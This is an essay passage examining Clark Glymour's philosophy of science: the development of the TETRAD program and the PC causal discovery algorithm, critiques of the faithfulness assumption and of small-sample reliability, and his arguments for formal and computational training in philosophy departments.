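A working program can also show that something is possible. In 1992 Glymour wrote that no artificial system could learn a human language from the kind of data available to a child. Today's language models train on far more text than any child hears, but they converse fluently, so computation is evidently enough for that. Glymour's question, however, was how such a thing is possible, and a model's success does not answer it if nobody can explain how the model does it.

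The two views therefore conflict only if each claims to cover the whole of AI. *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 1991) examined 150 papers and found two methodologies, one centred on formal models and the other on building systems. Cohen judged each incomplete and recommended combining them. Glymour also wrote that philosophy, though a priori, should not be separated from empirical knowledge, and that whether people ought to correct their mistakes depends partly on what science discovers about their limitations.

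### Whether people are bounded in this way

The limits on computation apply to people only if human thought is Turing-computable, meaning that an idealised computer could reproduce it step by step. Glymour doubted that it had to be. He compared people to the solar system. One could call a rocket's thrust an input to that system and its path under the planets' gravity an output, but both vary continuously, whereas a Turing machine works on separate symbols. He argued that physicists could not get far with Turing-computable functions alone, and that since people are physical systems too, it would be surprising if such functions described them adequately. Human abilities might depend on what kind of physical system a person is rather than on any program the person runs.

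Continuity alone does not show that people escape these limits. Engineers calculate the paths of spacecraft on digital computers as accurately as they need to, and mathematicians have extended the idea of computability to continuous quantities. People would escape the limits only if some of their thinking depended on a process that no computer could approximate, and Glymour gave no example of one. Such a process might get around the theorem about contradictions, but a finite brain with noisy signals still could not store a separate probability for every combination of a few thousand sentences.

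## Should philosophers write algorithms?

Glymour's best example of the methods he wants from philosophers is a way of finding causes in data. Correlation alone is a poor guide to what to do. People with yellowed fingers were once much more likely to get lung cancer later in life, but smoking caused both the stains and the cancer. As Glymour told Marshall, the surgeon general advised people not to smoke, rather than to wear gloves.

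### From four variables to any number

Around 1960 the sociologist Hubert Blalock, following Herbert Simon's ideas, proposed choosing between causal theories by checking whether correlations disappear where each theory predicts they should. If smoking causes both yellow fingers and cancer, and neither causes the other, then yellow fingers and cancer should be uncorrelated among people who smoke the same amount. A partial correlation is the correlation that remains after allowing for a third variable. According to Glymour's *Rabbit Hunting* (1999), Blalock applied the idea only to simple models with at most four variables and gave no general algorithm.

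Glymour read Blalock's book and saw in it a special case of a general problem about causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. If he could work out which correlations any given graph implied, he could search for the graphs that fitted the data. He told Sprenger that he asked every quantitative social scientist he could find, searched the literature for a month and wrote to a leading graph theorist, but found no answer. So he bought a computer terminal to share with his students, and they worked on the problem themselves.

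Their 1987 program, TETRAD, took its name from an older idea of the psychologist Charles Spearman. Suppose that a single hidden ability influences scores on four tests, with strengths *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and that nothing else connects the scores. Then the correlation between the first two tests is *ab* and the correlation between the other two is *cd*, so their product is *abcd*. Pairing the tests differently gives the same product. If the products differ in a large sample, a single common cause probably doesn't fully explain the correlations. TETRAD tested equations of this kind and suggested causal links to add to a model. In the one application that anyone had independently verified, it correctly predicted the order of several questions in a well-known questionnaire, though Glymour wrote that this was perhaps luck.

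TETRAD still needed a starting model. In 1988 the group read Judea Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* and learned from it how to derive independences from a graph. (Glymour misremembered the title and date in the 2013 interview.) The remaining difficulty was the number of graphs. There are 543 possible causal graphs without loops for four variables and about 4.2 × 10^18 for ten. A computer checking a million graphs per second would need more than 130,000 years to get through the ten-variable graphs. One afternoon Peter Spirtes rang Glymour and said he thought he saw how to solve the problem. In 1991 they published the PC algorithm, named after their first initials.

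### How the PC algorithm works

The algorithm depends on two main assumptions about how causes are related to probabilities:

- **The causal Markov condition.** Once you know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can tell you anything more about it. If you know how much someone has smoked, the colour of their fingers tells you nothing further about their risk of cancer.
- **Faithfulness.** Every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph, and none comes from influences that happen to cancel out.

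*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey of the statistical tests involved, adds two more: there are no unmeasured common causes, and the tests give the right answers. Given all this, the procedure is fairly simple:

1. Join every pair of variables with a line.
2. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent. Then do the same for variables that are independent when one neighbouring variable is held fixed, then two, and so on.
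3. Look for cases where X and Y both have a line to Z but not to each other. If separating X from Y did not require holding Z fixed, point both lines into Z. This makes Z a "collider".
4. Add an arrowhead to any other line if pointing it the opposite way would create a loop or a new collider. Leave the remaining lines without arrowheads.

Suppose X and Y are independent, each with variance 1, and Z = X + Y + noise, where the noise is independent of both and also has variance 1. The algorithm starts with a line between each pair of variables. X and Y have a correlation of 0, so it removes the line between them. Z has variance 3, so its correlation with each of the others is 1/√3, or about 0.58, and those lines stay. Since the algorithm removed the line between X and Y without holding Z fixed, it points both remaining lines into Z.

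The partial correlation of X and Y given Z confirms this:

(0 − 1/√3 × 1/√3) / (1 − 1/3) = −0.5

The correlation is negative because, among cases with the same total, a higher X usually goes with a lower Y. If X had caused Z and Z had caused Y, X and Y would have been correlated, and holding Z fixed would have removed the correlation. The same would be true if Z had caused both of them, so the algorithm could not have told these two graphs apart and would have left the lines without arrowheads. Carnegie Mellon University describes the basic idea by saying that correlation cannot determine the causal relation between two variables, but can sometimes determine causal relations when there are three or more.

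With ten variables there are 45 pairs, so the first round takes 45 tests. The second takes at most 360, because each pair has eight other variables to hold fixed, one at a time. If the true graph has few arrows, the algorithm soon removes most of the lines and can finish quickly. If the graph has many arrows, the number of tests can still grow exponentially.

### Cancelling causes and small samples

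The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objected to an early version of the faithfulness assumption in the 1987 book. One of her examples was an experiment in Texas and Georgia in which randomly chosen, newly released prisoners received monthly payments for six months. A year later, their rearrest rate was no different from that of the prisoners who had received nothing. The project's leaders nevertheless concluded that the payments reduced crime. They supposed that the payments discouraged work and that unemployment leads to crime, so the payments must also have reduced crime in another way, by exactly enough to cancel the increase. Nobody had collected data on whether the former prisoners were working.

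Glymour and his students rejected this explanation because it relied on perfect cancellation. Cartwright replied that whether unemployment causes reoffending is an empirical question, and "there is no way to know short of looking". In *Rabbit Hunting*, Glymour answered that her view would make inference from observational studies hopeless, because one could always suppose that unobserved causes were perfectly cancelling the association in the data.

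Glymour is right that research of this kind needs some such assumption, but some systems are designed to make influences cancel. A thermostat turns up the heating on cold days, so indoor temperature may have almost no correlation with outdoor temperature, even though the cold affects it both directly and through the heating. PC could easily remove the line between the two temperatures, which should be there.

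Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines developed the full theory in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993). The philosopher Paul Humphreys and the statistician David Freedman reviewed the book harshly in *The Grand Leap* (1996, reprinted in 2009). They wrote that advocates of the algorithms had "no real success stories to report", and that the problem they had solved was far removed from drawing causal conclusions from imperfect data. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines defended the book in *Reply to Humphreys and Freedman's review of causation, prediction, and search* (1997), but Freedman and Humphreys maintained in *Are there algorithms that discover causal structure?* (1999) that the theorems had "no implications for samples of any realistic size".

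The critics had also complained that the methods claimed to need no knowledge of the subject. This seems unfair, since the algorithms can take background knowledge as input and the proofs of their correctness rest on stated assumptions. The critics' point about sample size is stronger. If two variables have a true correlation of 0.1 and a researcher has data on 100 people, a standard test at the 5% level will miss the correlation about five times out of six. PC will then remove a line that belongs in the graph, which can lead it to point other lines the wrong way. The theorems guarantee the right answer only as the sample grows without limit. As with learning in the limit, there is no guarantee of how soon the answer will be right.

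Recent tests suggest that the methods are useful but unreliable. *FoundCause* (2026) compared several of them on 14 benchmark datasets. Its score combines the share of true arrows a method finds with the share of the method's own arrows that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. PC averaged 0.449, and the best of the other classical methods averaged 0.516. The scoring slightly penalizes PC, because it counts a line without an arrowhead as partly wrong even when the data cannot settle the direction. In *CausalArena*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested methods on 1,200 artificial systems with known causes and on real datasets. They found that no method was best everywhere, and that success on artificial data did not reliably carry over to real data.

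How much these errors matter depends on what the methods are for. In Glymour's *The Theory of Search Is the Economics of Discovery*, the first questions about a search method are what it is searching for and what would count as getting it right. He described the 1987 book's aim as finding alternative explanations that social scientists had overlooked, since they usually considered very few. A method that gets many arrows wrong can still be valuable for that if somebody tests its suggestions. Without further evidence, it would be a poor basis for changing a hospital's treatment policy.

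### Theories that others can use

Humphreys and Freedman also complained that the algorithms did not resolve the old philosophical questions about what causation means. Glymour could readily agree. The causal Markov condition and faithfulness connect causes with probabilities without defining "cause", and he thinks the most fruitful philosophy usually works this way.

In the 2018 interview, Glymour contrasted two ways of doing philosophy. The Socratic way is to look for necessary and sufficient conditions for, say, being virtuous, and to test each proposal against counterexamples. The Euclidean way is to state axioms and work out what follows. Euclid defined a point as "that which has no part", but his proofs never use the definition. Glymour asked Marshall to imagine that the history of geometry had instead consisted of attempts to say exactly what a point is. His modern examples included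 Frank Ramsey's theory of decision, which economists still use, and David Hilbert and Paul Bernays's axioms for logic, which he called a critical step towards the theory of computation. He said Socratic philosophy "has no comparable fruits", though he allowed that it can warn people against superficial definitions.

The argument is that if the best philosophy yields theories that others can use, philosophers should learn the skills to produce them, and universities should reward departments that do.

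The examples are impressive, but Glymour chose them because they succeeded. They do not show how often axioms produce nothing useful, or how much informal work came first. Alan Turing's definition of a mechanical procedure, for example, rested on an informal analysis of what a person calculating with pencil and paper can do. Without it, there would have been little reason to think the mathematics captured the right concept.

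The history of PC is less clear on this point. In *Rabbit Hunting*, Glymour praised a 1979 essay in which Cartwright distinguished causes from associations and connected causes with strategies for action. His group's theory eventually incorporated some of her ideas, but he wrote that he and his students had started work without appreciating the essay, so it did not lead directly to the algorithm. Still, the essay suggests that someone working informally can see what a formal theory needs to capture before anyone has produced one.

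### What philosophers should learn

Glymour's complaint to Sprenger about students who cannot code was part of a broader criticism of how philosophers of science learn their subject. He said that most students could do only elementary statistics, and that their theses were "book reports" on some piece of science, with commentary. Even those with mathematical talent, he said, were often afraid that proving something formal and scientifically relevant would leave them without a career, because their advisers told them so. He based these claims on what he had seen at the neighbouring University of Pittsburgh and in job applications, and he acknowledged exceptions.

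In his 2011 manifesto, Glymour listed the tools of a priori inquiry as "opinion, logic, mathematics and the theory and practice of computation". He said most philosophers used only opinion and called it intuition. He compared this to walking on one's fingertips despite having perfectly good legs, though he did not think such work was always worthless.

Hannes Leitgeb, who works on mathematical philosophy in Munich, took a more pluralist view in the blog discussion that followed. He regarded mathematical philosophy as one way of doing philosophy, which could be very useful for many questions in any part of the subject. But people can also misuse formal tools, or use them unnecessarily to show off. Others worried that the manifesto would alienate philosophers who might otherwise have been sympathetic to formal work.

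Leitgeb's view is compatible with teaching more statistics and programming, and conflicts only with the idea that every philosopher needs them. The work on causes is an example of a division of labour. Glymour recognised the general problem in Blalock's book, Kevin Kelly was the first to program the general case, and Spirtes found the key to PC. This is a good argument for having people with these skills in a department and for giving students the chance to acquire them, but a weaker one for requiring someone who studies Plato to have them.

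AI has also made the case for learning to code weaker than it was in 2013. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (Zheng, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents an online platform where people can run PC and many other algorithms without writing code. AI agents help them prepare the data, choose a method and interpret the results. Users still have to judge whether there might be an unmeasured common cause and what a line without an arrowhead means, so understanding what an algorithm assumes is as important as ever.

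Researchers disagree about how much more AI should do. Spirtes, who co-wrote the paper, and his colleagues argue that agents should not supply any of the arrows, because nobody could then tell whether an arrow came from the data or from something the language model had read. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) favours combining language models' output with statistical algorithms, because studies in medicine, climate science and elsewhere have found that the algorithms are not good enough alone. These positions may be closer than they look, since a language model could suggest an arrow and an expert could decide whether to adopt it as an explicit assumption.

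### What makes a department worth keeping

In the manifesto's most controversial passage, Glymour imagined himself as a university administrator who had to cut the budget. He would see no need for a department of clever philosophers who influenced only one another. He would keep one that brought in a million dollars a year in grants and fellowships, produced work that several other subjects used, and taught undergraduates well.

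Critics pointed out that grants also reward philosophy that Glymour would probably not favour. Some of the largest grants in the preceding years had gone to Alfred Mele's project on free will and John Hawthorne's on the epistemology of religion, both with money from the Templeton Foundation. Applying for grants also takes time away from research, and a department that depends on grants has to work on what funders want. A philosopher who lived on research grants replied that without them there would be fewer jobs in philosophy.

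Influence on other subjects is a better test than income, and Glymour mentioned both. But influence can take decades to appear. Frege's logic became important to computing long after his death, and an administrator in his lifetime would have had little reason to expect it.

The manifesto gives a good argument against relying on grants. Glymour wrote that philosophy departments could shelter people who ask questions that scientists' training leads them to overlook, and that such people might save the discipline. He said he was one of them. When he began looking for a general method of finding causes, the experts he consulted had nothing to offer, and a grant panel of those experts might well have turned him down. He could keep his group together because Carnegie Mellon let him decide whom to hire for its new department.
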